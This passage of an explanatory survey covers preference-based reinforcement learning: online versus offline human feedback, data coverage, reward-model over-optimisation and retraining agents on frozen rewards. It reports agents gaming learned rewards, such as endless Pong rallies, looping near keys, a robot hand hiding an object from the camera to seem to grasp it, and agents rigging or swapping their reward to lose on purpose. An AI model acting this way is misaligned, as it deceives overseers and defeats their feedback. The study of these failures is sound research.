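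Both steps have an advantage of 0 relative to the best policy, so by that measure neither group should have a preference. Relative to the coin-toss policy, the step from cell 3 has an advantage of +5 and the other step has +1, so the first group should choose the step from cell 3 about 98% of the time, while the second group should still have no preference. If both groups favoured the step from cell 3 equally, that would support Marklund and Van Roy's model, which predicts this preference because the step ends closer to the exit.

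A task with a narrow shortcut would show more clearly whether people judge clips relative to the best policy or the agent's current one. The shortcut is the best route for an agent that never slips but a bad one for an agent that often does. People who judge relative to the best policy should favour the shortcut whichever agent they have watched, while people who judge relative to the current policy should reject it if their agent often slips. If they reject it, the reward model would learn to penalise the shortcut, and those comparisons would mislead the agent once it had stopped slipping.

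## Whether feedback must cover what the agent is doing now

Old comparisons can mislead an agent even if people judge every clip by the same standard. A clip shows what the agent was doing when the program recorded it. When the agent later learns to do other things, its reward for them comes from a model trained on little or no evidence about them.

Suppose people judge clips of the coin-toss agent in the corridor, and the resulting reward model is wrong by 0.1 points per step on average. Steps right from cell 4 make up 5% of that agent's steps, but 25% of the steps of an agent that always goes right. If the whole error falls on that step, the model is wrong by 2 points there, and its average error over the new agent's steps is 0.5. In general, the average error can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step and how often that step appears in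 the clips, which is 5 in this example. If the new policy takes a step that appears in none of the clips, the average error has no upper limit.

The agent also shifts its behaviour towards whatever the model rewards most. It will therefore tend to find behaviour that the model overrates and neglect good behaviour that the model has never learned to reward.

### A Pong player that never tries to win

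An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point. Suppose it loses 20 points in 1,000 steps and wins none. About half of its 25-step clips then contain a lost point, and in the rest the ball stays in play. People prefer a clip without a lost point to a clip with one, and call all other pairs a tie. A simple reward model with one number for each event might learn −3 for losing a point and 0 for keeping the ball in play. No clip shows the agent winning a point, so the penalty on large weights keeps the reward for winning one at 0 as well.

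These are the totals for three policies over 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Points won | Points lost | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained play | 0 | 20 | −20 | −60 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacking play | 10 | 2 | 8 | −6 |

Attacking play is the best of the three, but the model rates it below an endless rally because it sometimes loses points and gets no reward for the ones it wins. A neural network might even penalise winning, because a ball leaving the screen on the left looks much like one leaving on the right.

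Later comparisons can correct the model. Suppose people compare clips of won points with clips of plain rallies, and only the reward for winning a point changes. Attacking play earns more reward than an endless rally once the reward for a won point exceeds 0.6, which takes about 15 answers at the earlier example's learning rate of 0.1. These answers have to come before the agent plays nothing but endless rallies, because after that it wins no points and comparisons between its new clips are all ties. Feedback during training helps because an agent that is still learning to return the ball will win some points by accident.

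Christiano and colleagues tested *offline feedback*, which people give once beforehand, against *online feedback*, which they give throughout training. When the program asked for comparisons only at the beginning, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The team attributes these failures to a reward model that captured only part of the true reward, because the state distribution shifted as the agent learned. They conclude that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

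That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. As in the team's other ablations, a simulated judge made the comparisons, and each task had only three or five runs. The team plots the results for both kinds of task but describes only the Pong failure in detail. More importantly, the offline comparisons all showed an untrained agent. The ablation is good evidence that thousands of comparisons of bad play are a poor basis for learning to play well, but it doesn't show whether a fixed set of comparisons would work if it included some good play. Metz and colleagues used fixed clips from agents at many stages of training, and their results suggest that such a set can sometimes work.

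### When a fixed set of comparisons is enough

Collecting all the feedback before training has practical advantages. People don't have to be available while the agent trains, and nobody has to run a half-trained policy on a real robot to produce new clips. Researchers can also test several methods on the same answers.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how hard it was to collect judgements, train the reward model and train the language model all at once. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and they could often find it only by switching briefly to offline training. By the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

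In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues work out what a fixed dataset has to contain. They assume that people compare whole runs. Let $d^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy π produces the run τ, and let $\mu(\tau)$ be the probability that τ appears as the first run of a pair in the dataset. The data *cover* π if every run that π can produce also has some chance of appearing in the dataset, or in symbols:

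$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)} < \infty.$$

The coin-toss agent walks straight to the exit in one run out of 16, so its runs cover the always-right policy with $C_{\text{tr}} = 16$. In a corridor of 21 cells, the straight walk takes 20 steps, and $C_{\text{tr}}$ is about a million.

If the data cover a policy, an algorithm can learn one almost as good. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the number of comparisons. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $C_{\text{tr}}$, although a reward model that generalises well from one run to another can need far fewer. The dataset can consist mostly of bad runs, provided it includes a small share of good ones and there are enough comparisons.

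Comparisons can fail to identify the best behavior even when each good step appears somewhere in the data. Suppose a robot makes two choices, each between X and Y, and the dataset contains only the runs XY and YX. Each option appears in half the runs at each choice. Both runs total 1 point whether X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, or the reverse. People will call every pair a tie, so no number of comparisons can show whether XX or YY is best.

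Zhan and colleagues prove that in some tasks no algorithm can overcome a problem of this kind. An agent that observes the reward for each step doesn't face this problem. For such agents, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), coverage of the best policy's individual steps is both necessary and sufficient. Short clips should also help, since a person who sees only the robot's first choice can judge it on its own.

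### Why the best-fitting reward can be the wrong one

Zhan and colleagues use a pessimistic algorithm to get their guarantee. It keeps the reward function that fits people's answers best, along with every other that fits almost as well. It then scores each policy under the least favourable of these functions, relative to the runs in the dataset, and picks the policy with the highest score.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows why this caution can be necessary. In its example, all but one of the comparisons are between the same two actions, and the remaining one involves a third. If that one comparison goes the wrong way, the best-fitting reward function gives the highest reward to an inferior action, however many times the first two are compared. The average loss therefore never falls below a fixed amount. On the same data,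 a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks towards zero.

A pessimistic Pong agent avoids relying on rewards that the data don't support, but it wouldn't learn to win. The early clips are consistent with a won point being worth 3, 0 or −3, so the agent would plan for −3 and keep the rally going, with no way of finding out that winning is good.

Too much caution is also a problem in applied work. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to answer online reviews, using preferences from existing data because collecting feedback from users during training is expensive. It argues that the usual offline methods keep the model too close to mediocre training examples, so it lets the model move further from them while still trying to stay within what the data support.

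The guarantee also depends on demanding conditions: the reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and people must choose according to the assumed formula. Finding the pessimistic policy is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for use in practice. The number of comparisons in the guarantee rises steeply with the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it is about 19 million times higher when runs can differ by 10 points than when they can differ by 1, all else equal. This is because people pick a far better run nearly every time, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

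### Which clips to show people

Designers who collect comparisons during training still have to choose which clips to compare. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

In Pong, choosing the pairs that the models disagree about most could help. Suppose 1% of the candidate pairs include a won point, so about 1% of randomly chosen pairs would too. The program drew ten candidates for every pair it kept, so if the models disagreed most about won points, up to 10% of the pairs people saw would include one. But the models may disagree just as much about something that makes no difference to the agent.

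Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found one way this happens. They tested PEBBLE, which draws clips from the agent's stored experience, on a simple task where the agent had to cross a square to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The clips often showed places that the current policy no longer visited, whether the program chose them by disagreement or at random. People's answers might have improved the reward model as a whole, but they did little to help the agent with what it was doing at the time.

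To fix this, they choose pairs at random from only the most recent runs. They also train the agent more often on recent experience and cut each judged clip into shorter ones to get extra training examples. On six movement tasks and three tasks with a robot arm, their method generally learned more from the same number of comparisons than PEBBLE and a later method, SURF. A simulated judge made the comparisons, and each result comes from five training runs.

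The full method has three parts, so those results don't isolate the effect of the choice of clips. When Hu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, recent clips helped, but the method succeeded only with both recent clips and more training on recent experience. In a more direct test, they took 20% or 50% of the pairs from the agent's whole history instead of its latest runs, and performance fell.

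The timing of the feedback also seemed to matter. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, agents trained with this method at first did better than agents that received the true reward, but stopped improving after the feedback ended. When the judge kept answering throughout training, the agents often learned faster than those with the true reward, and on one task they reached a higher score. However, agents with continued feedback also received more comparisons in total, so timing may not explain all of the improvement.

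None of this explains why random pairs sometimes worked better in 2017. Christiano et al. used reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from fresh experience, and Hu and colleagues say such methods avoid the problem because their queries naturally cover current behaviour. A more likely reason is that disagreement doesn't measure how useful an answer will be, as when a query compares two crashes that the agent already avoids.

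Newer methods try to estimate that usefulness or to give people better clips to judge. *OPRIDE* (2026) chooses questions from a fixed dataset, where there is no recent behaviour to favour. It looks for the answers that would reveal most about the best policy, rather than about the reward function. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips and also gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states that it has rarely visited and that people seem to prefer. The extra reward could matter for an agent stuck in endless rallies, whose recent clips are so alike that choosing among them makes little difference.

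### Fresh judgements and fresh responses in language models

In research on language models, "online" can mean that people keep judging new responses, which is what Ziegler and colleagues tested. It can also mean that the model keeps writing new responses for an old reward model to score, without new human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

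| Condition | Behaviour the agent learns from | When the judgements come |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, main method | Its own, fresh | Throughout training |
| Christiano and colleagues, offline ablation | Its own, fresh | At the start |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | Its own, fresh | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, offline | Its own, fresh | At the start |
| Tang and colleagues, online | Its own, fresh | At the start |
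| Tang and colleagues, offline | A fixed dataset | At the start |

Tang and colleagues use "online" for a kind of training similar to the one Christiano and colleagues call "offline". In both, the agent keeps producing new behaviour, but its reward is based only on old judgements.

Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four responses from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In the offline condition, all the responses came from the original model. In the online condition, people also judged responses from the model as it changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times.

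Fresh judgements made no clear difference when the model continued stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 judgements in each condition, people preferred the online model's text 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. Fresh judgements made more difference in summarising, with 60,000 judgements in each condition. In the detailed results, people preferred the online model's summaries for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

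These results are noisy. Training several models with human feedback was expensive, so the team had no good estimate of how much the results vary from run to run. A model trained on 60,000 judgements even lost to one trained on 30,000 for 60% of the Reddit posts. The advantage on both summarising tasks still suggests that fresh judgements helped, but by how much is uncertain. The team thinks the style tasks may have needed fresh judgements less because a model can learn them from very little data.

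Ziegler and colleagues also limited how far the model could move away from the responses that people had judged first. If *r* is the learned reward, π the model in training and ρ the original model, the reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term penalises responses that have become much more likely than they were under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the *KL divergence*, a common measure of how much the new model differs from the original.

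Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using models that had moved equally far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for people and had it judge the responses in four public datasets. A smaller preference model then learned from these judgements. In online training, the language model wrote new pairs of responses and the preference model picked the better one. In offline training, the language model learned directly from the judged pairs in the dataset. Both kinds of training used the same loss function.

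Online training generally gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best results were better on all four datasets. This wasn't obvious in advance, because the preference model had learned from the same judgements that the offline model received. In both conditions, performance eventually fell as training continued. The preference model also became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data, a weakness that fresh human judgements are meant to correct.

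Tang and colleagues tested whether online training worked better simply because it covered more kinds of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This closed much of the gap on one dataset but helped little on the other three. Offline training on responses from the finished online model also worked badly, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. The most useful fixed data resembled what the model was already writing when training began. The team concludes that a model benefits from learning from its own responses as it changes. It used small models and a simulated judge, so the gap may be a different size in current chat models.

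*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why fresh responses help even without new judgements. It studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on fixed comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the data only compare responses A and B, and people prefer A. DPO makes A more likely relative to B, but its loss doesn't depend on response C, so C can become more likely by accident. If the model keeps generating responses during training, it will start to produce C, and the KL penalty can then make C less likely again.

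They prove that DPO needs data that cover every policy it might learn, whereas reinforcement learning on a reward model only needs data that cover policies close to the original model. Tang's shuffled data are consistent with this, because responses from a single training run are far from covering every possible policy.

Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that generates fresh responses only to measure and limit the KL divergence. It did better than ordinary DPO at summarising and on general chat tests. The fresh responses therefore helped even though no person or reward model judged them.

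A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the old judgements still apply, though. Suppose the original model gives a certain response one time in a million and the new model gives it half the time. The KL divergence is only about 6.2, close to the 6 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their descriptive writing task, yet the response has become 500,000 times more common. If the reward model is wrong about that response, keeping the KL divergence this small won't prevent the harm.

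Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in batches, as a compromise between online and offline feedback. People judge a batch of responses, the reward model learns from their judgements and is then frozen, and the language model trains on it before people judge its new responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes the same basic loop in work on language models, where each new comparison is added to the data used to compute the next policy.

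In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) also choose the questions in each batch more carefully. Their algorithm gathers pairs of runs and selects those whose comparison should tell it most about the reward. Because the questions come in batches, several people can answer at the same time. In their tests, the algorithm was competitive with learning from the true reward, with only a small number of comparisons.

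With batches, the agent still trains for a while on old judgements, so designers have to decide how long each round should last. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data slightly did no harm, but shuffling it more reduced performance considerably. This suggests that a model can learn from slightly outdated responses, but the test didn't measure how quickly human judgements go out of date.

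## Whether the learned reward works for another agent

When people keep judging an agent's latest behaviour, they correct the reward model's errors on the behaviour that agent tries. The model may still give high rewards to bad behaviour that the agent never tried, and nobody would have noticed. A good agent at the end of training therefore doesn't prove that the model has captured the task.

Researchers can test whether a learned reward works for another agent by *relearning*. They freeze the finished reward model, train a new agent on it from scratch and evaluate that agent by the true reward. Unlike the models in the offline ablation of Christiano et al., the frozen model has learned from comparisons made throughout training, including many comparisons of good play.

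### New agents on old Atari rewards

Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on their nine Atari games, training a new agent for 50 million steps on the reward model from their best run of each game. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, yet none did significantly better than the agents that had learned while the reward model was still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

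During ordinary training, that behaviour would have appeared in the clips, and the judge could have marked it down. Ordinary runs did have temporary drops of this kind, especially when the judge made mistakes, but the problem persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

The models' fit to the comparisons was a poor predictor of whether new agents would fail. Ties put a lower limit on the loss, because no model can predict them with certainty. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to this limit, yet the new agents failed. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the limit, because the simulated judge distinguished clips that differed by a single point. The model missed these differences but learned that crashes are bad, which was enough to train a good driver.

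A reward model can also get the total right over a long stretch of play while rewarding the wrong moments, and Ibarz and colleagues think agents exploited this in some games. For example, if a model rewards approaching a key as well as picking it up, an agent can collect reward forever by repeatedly approaching the key and retreating.

Fresh feedback corrects only the faults that people recognise as faults. In Pong and Breakout, the people giving feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. This happened during ordinary training, while people were still answering questions.

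### Better agents, worse reward models

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied what makes relearning fail. They call the agent that produces the clips the *sampler* and the new agent the *relearner*. Their main experiment used Half-Cheetah, the two-legged robot, with a simulated judge that compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds.

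The team varied how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they produced ten reward models, then trained five relearners on each model with the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

Samplers that trained for longer ran better, but their reward models produced worse relearners. This may be because clips from a 1-million-step run ranged from poor to good running, while most clips from an 8-million-step run showed good running. The team suspects that a reward model trained on so few comparisons of poor and middling behaviour cannot guide an untrained agent. Confirming this would take another experiment, such as one that added clips of bad running to the data from the longest runs.

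A new agent trained on a learned reward can fail for two reasons. The reward model may assign more reward to the wrong behaviour, as it did in Private Eye. Or it may rank the best behaviour highest but give an untrained agent no useful signal for learning it. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the failed agent earns more predicted reward than a successful one. The Half-Cheetah curves show only true returns, so either explanation is possible.

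In their second experiment, McKinney and colleagues ruled out the difficulty of learning from scratch as an explanation for failure. They used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside half from an outside half. Rewards range from −1 to 10, and the agent earns them by staying inside. Instead of training relearners by trial and error, the team calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward, so a bad policy meant that the reward was at fault.

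The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little evidence about the outside half. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The networks had given some outside cells high rewards for no reason. When the team averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers performed about the same as before.

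Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes. If one network gives an outside cell a reward of 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, well below the 10 available inside. Averaging wouldn't help if all five made the same mistake. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model on Atari, so an ensemble might have prevented some of their failures, but nobody has shown this.

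Longer sampler training doesn't always harm the reward model. It made no clear difference to the relearners in a third environment, an empty room of 10 by 10 cells with one goal. The team thinks this is because the task was so small that a sampler either solved it completely or failed completely. All three experiments used simulated judges and simple true rewards.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong thing

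Another way to test a reward model is to examine which parts of its input affect its output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* for models they had fitted directly to the true reward, using recordings of expert play. Fitting a model this way should be easier than learning from comparisons.

In one task, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal block, which earned it a reward of 1. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so the block disappears from the image. The reward model had apparently learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. The team confirmed this by editing the images. When they deleted the block, the model predicted a reward close to 1 wherever the agent was. When they added a second block, it predicted about 0 even when the agent had just reached the first.

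Agents trained on this model nevertheless did almost as well as agents with the true reward, even in a new version of the task with two goals. In that version, the model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for every other step, so the agent still headed for a goal. The model would fail if the grid contained an object that made all the goal blocks vanish, because the agent would go to that object instead. Successful relearning therefore shows only that a reward model works in the environment where the new agent trained.

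On Atari, the team's model for Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. When they removed the display, the predictions became noisy, although a new agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. The Breakout model relied on the ball instead, because that game updates its score display one step too late to be useful. These results support the decision by Christiano's team to black out the score.

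*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports much worse failures with reward models fitted to comparisons. A simulated judge made 52,326 comparisons for each of three robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. The team then tested the models on comparisons of new runs and trained agents on the learned rewards.

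| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the failing agent above the successful one, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded runs, for example, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face, so moving it further back almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving back rather than getting close, and the new agent carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the agent folded its arm and spun.

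Removing the irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it incorrectly.

The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 52,326 comparisons probably came from only 324 runs, since 324 runs form exactly that many pairs. Comparing every run with every other gives the model more answers but no new situations.

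Mistakes by the judge made the problem worse without lowering test accuracy. Reward models trained on noisy answers were closer to the true reward on the recorded runs than models trained on perfect answers, but further from it in the situations the new agents reached. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

### How a small average error can ruin an agent

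Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a learned reward will work for another agent, because a large error on rare steps barely changes the average. Suppose that good steps, worth 1, and poor steps, worth 0, each make up 49.95% of the data. The remaining 0.1% are steps of a rare kind that is also worth 0. The reward model is exactly right about the good and poor steps but gives the rare steps a reward of 10. Its average error over the data is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, but an agent that maximises the learned reward will take only rare steps, for a predicted reward of 10 per step and a true reward of 0.

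Reducing the average error to 0.0005 would solve this problem, because the error on the rare steps could then be at most 0.5 and good steps would earn more. But steps that make up 0.005% of the data could still have an error of 10, and steps that never appear in the data don't affect the average. So no test error above zero guarantees good behaviour unless the designer also knows something about how often each kind of step appears.

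*Regularisation*, such as the penalty with strength β that Ziegler's team used, can help by keeping the agent close to the behaviour that people judged. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each option by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the learned reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the results for different strengths:

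| Penalty strength β | Share of rare steps | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 4.2% | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 9.28 | 0.06 |
| No penalty | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the true reward first rises a little and then collapses. This is *over-optimisation*, in which pursuing the learned reward past a certain point makes the true result worse. The predicted reward keeps rising, so a designer who sees only that number cannot tell when to stop. A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but the agent then doesn't take many more good steps than before.

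Penalising agents for leaving the recorded behaviour can also fail in practice. When Tien and colleagues tried it, the agents performed even worse. They had to estimate the penalty with another learned model, which the agents could also exploit.

### Over-optimisation in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They then optimised responses against these models and graded the responses with the original one.

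One of their methods was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks its favourite. The true reward, measured from the average response, closely followed the formula

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where KL is the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β now stand for constants that depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward then peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 responses. At *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the chosen response is no better than a random one. For reinforcement learning, the team found a similar curve with a logarithm, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

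Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Random errors alone can't easily explain the fall. If a reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as the true reward, only half of any predicted gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the predicted one.

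More comparisons and larger reward models reduced over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted choices barely better than chance. Training a larger language model against the reward model didn't make over-optimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse a reward model with a larger agent, though the team tried only two sizes.

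They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, but gave no better true reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same logarithmic curve to methods such as DPO.

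Gao and colleagues predicted that fresh judgements would help. If the language model covers the same distance $d$ in *k* rounds, with a new reward model in each round, their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model in four such rounds. Before each round, a larger reward model judged new responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but the gains faded after the third, and a little remained after the fourth. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did much better than those trained on only the latest comparisons.

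The team also compared ways of starting each round. Going back to the original language model and training it again on the new reward model was the most reliable, which makes relearning part of the method. This gives up some progress that further training might have made. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though the reward model had improved.

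A more recent result concerns how far a language model can usefully move for a given amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting, the average gain in true reward can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, *K* is the KL divergence that the designer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The second term in the brackets arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and, in this setting, give no information about any others. The best possible strategy is therefore to pick the best of those responses, and the largest of *n* normally distributed values exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

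If *p* is 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much feedback raises the limit by only 37%. The allowed KL divergence should also grow slowly, from roughly 7 to 13. A smaller allowance wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, but a real reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues therefore also trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, and clearly more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ growth from $\log M$ growth. The experiments involved no people, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a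 new policy.

### When the reward model only has to guide one agent

Defenders of the original method can reply that it was meant to train an agent, not to produce a reusable reward. If the agent does the task, errors in the reward for behaviour the agent never tries do no harm. Ibarz and colleagues take their results as support for training the agent and the reward model together, with people correcting each loophole as the agent finds it. McKinney and colleagues accept that this may be enough for an agent that only has to work passably in the environment where it trained, but they think such a method learns a policy from preferences and uses a reward function only as an intermediate step.

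The reply works if the designer keeps the finished policy, uses it in the same conditions and discards the reward model. It fails if someone wants to train a successor with a better algorithm, move the agent to a new environment or use the reward model to grade other systems. Even the original agent faces a similar problem to a new agent trained on the finished reward model if it keeps training after people stop giving feedback, because it can then learn behaviour that nobody will correct.

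Language models trained in batches fall between these cases. Each round is long enough for the policy to exploit errors in the frozen reward model, but the policy starts from a model whose responses people have judged, so the task is easier than it is for an Atari agent that starts from scratch.

Outside benchmarks, there is no true reward for grading a new agent trained on the learned reward. People have to compare clips of the new agent with clips of the old one. If they prefer the old agent but the reward model gives the new one a higher reward, they have found a fault in the reward model, and their comparisons can help correct it.

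## Whether the agent can steer the feedback it learns from

New comparisons can correct a faulty reward model, but the agent's actions affect what people see and how they answer. The agent can therefore get more reward either by doing the task better or by doing something else that happens to attract favourable feedback.

Its actions can affect the feedback in three ways:

- They can change which behaviour people judge. Once the Pong player had settled into endless rallies, people saw no more clips of won points.
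- They can change what people see, for example by hiding a failure.
- They can change what people want, so that people approve of something they would once have rejected.

Feedback can also change without the agent steering it. A trainer can expect more from a skilled agent than from a beginner without having been misled, and people's tastes can drift by themselves, as may have happened with Cobot's users.

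### A robot hand in front of the camera

In its 2017 post, OpenAI described an agent that changed what people saw. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The video gave people too little information about depth to tell the difference.

The robot could deceive people without planning to. If people prefer a clip in which the hand happens to cover the object, the reward model learns to reward that position, and the robot returns to it. More comparisons won't correct the error, because people who can't see the gap between the hand and the object will keep preferring those clips.

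OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. This fix was possible because someone had noticed the robot's trick. The post doesn't report how often the robot used it or how long it took to discover.

### When the agent can choose its own reward function

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. It defines a *learning process*, ρ, as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the agent's history of actions and observations is complete. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

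In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one. The kind of learning process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
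|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says either career with equal chances, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is *riggable* if the reward function that the agent will end up with, averaged over the possibilities, depends on its policy. It is *unriggable* if that average is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's history serves purely as evidence about those facts:

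$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the complete history, μ is a possible environment, and η is a fixed rule that links environments to reward functions.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. If asking her loses the child one point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 for a future banker and 1 instead of 0 for a future doctor. The child gives up a point under either reward function to end up with the one that gives higher scores. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like this.

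An unriggable process can still go wrong. When the parents would give independent answers, they sometimes disagree, and the child then determines its career by choosing which parent to ask. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will swap them.

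### Fixing the reward by what would have happened

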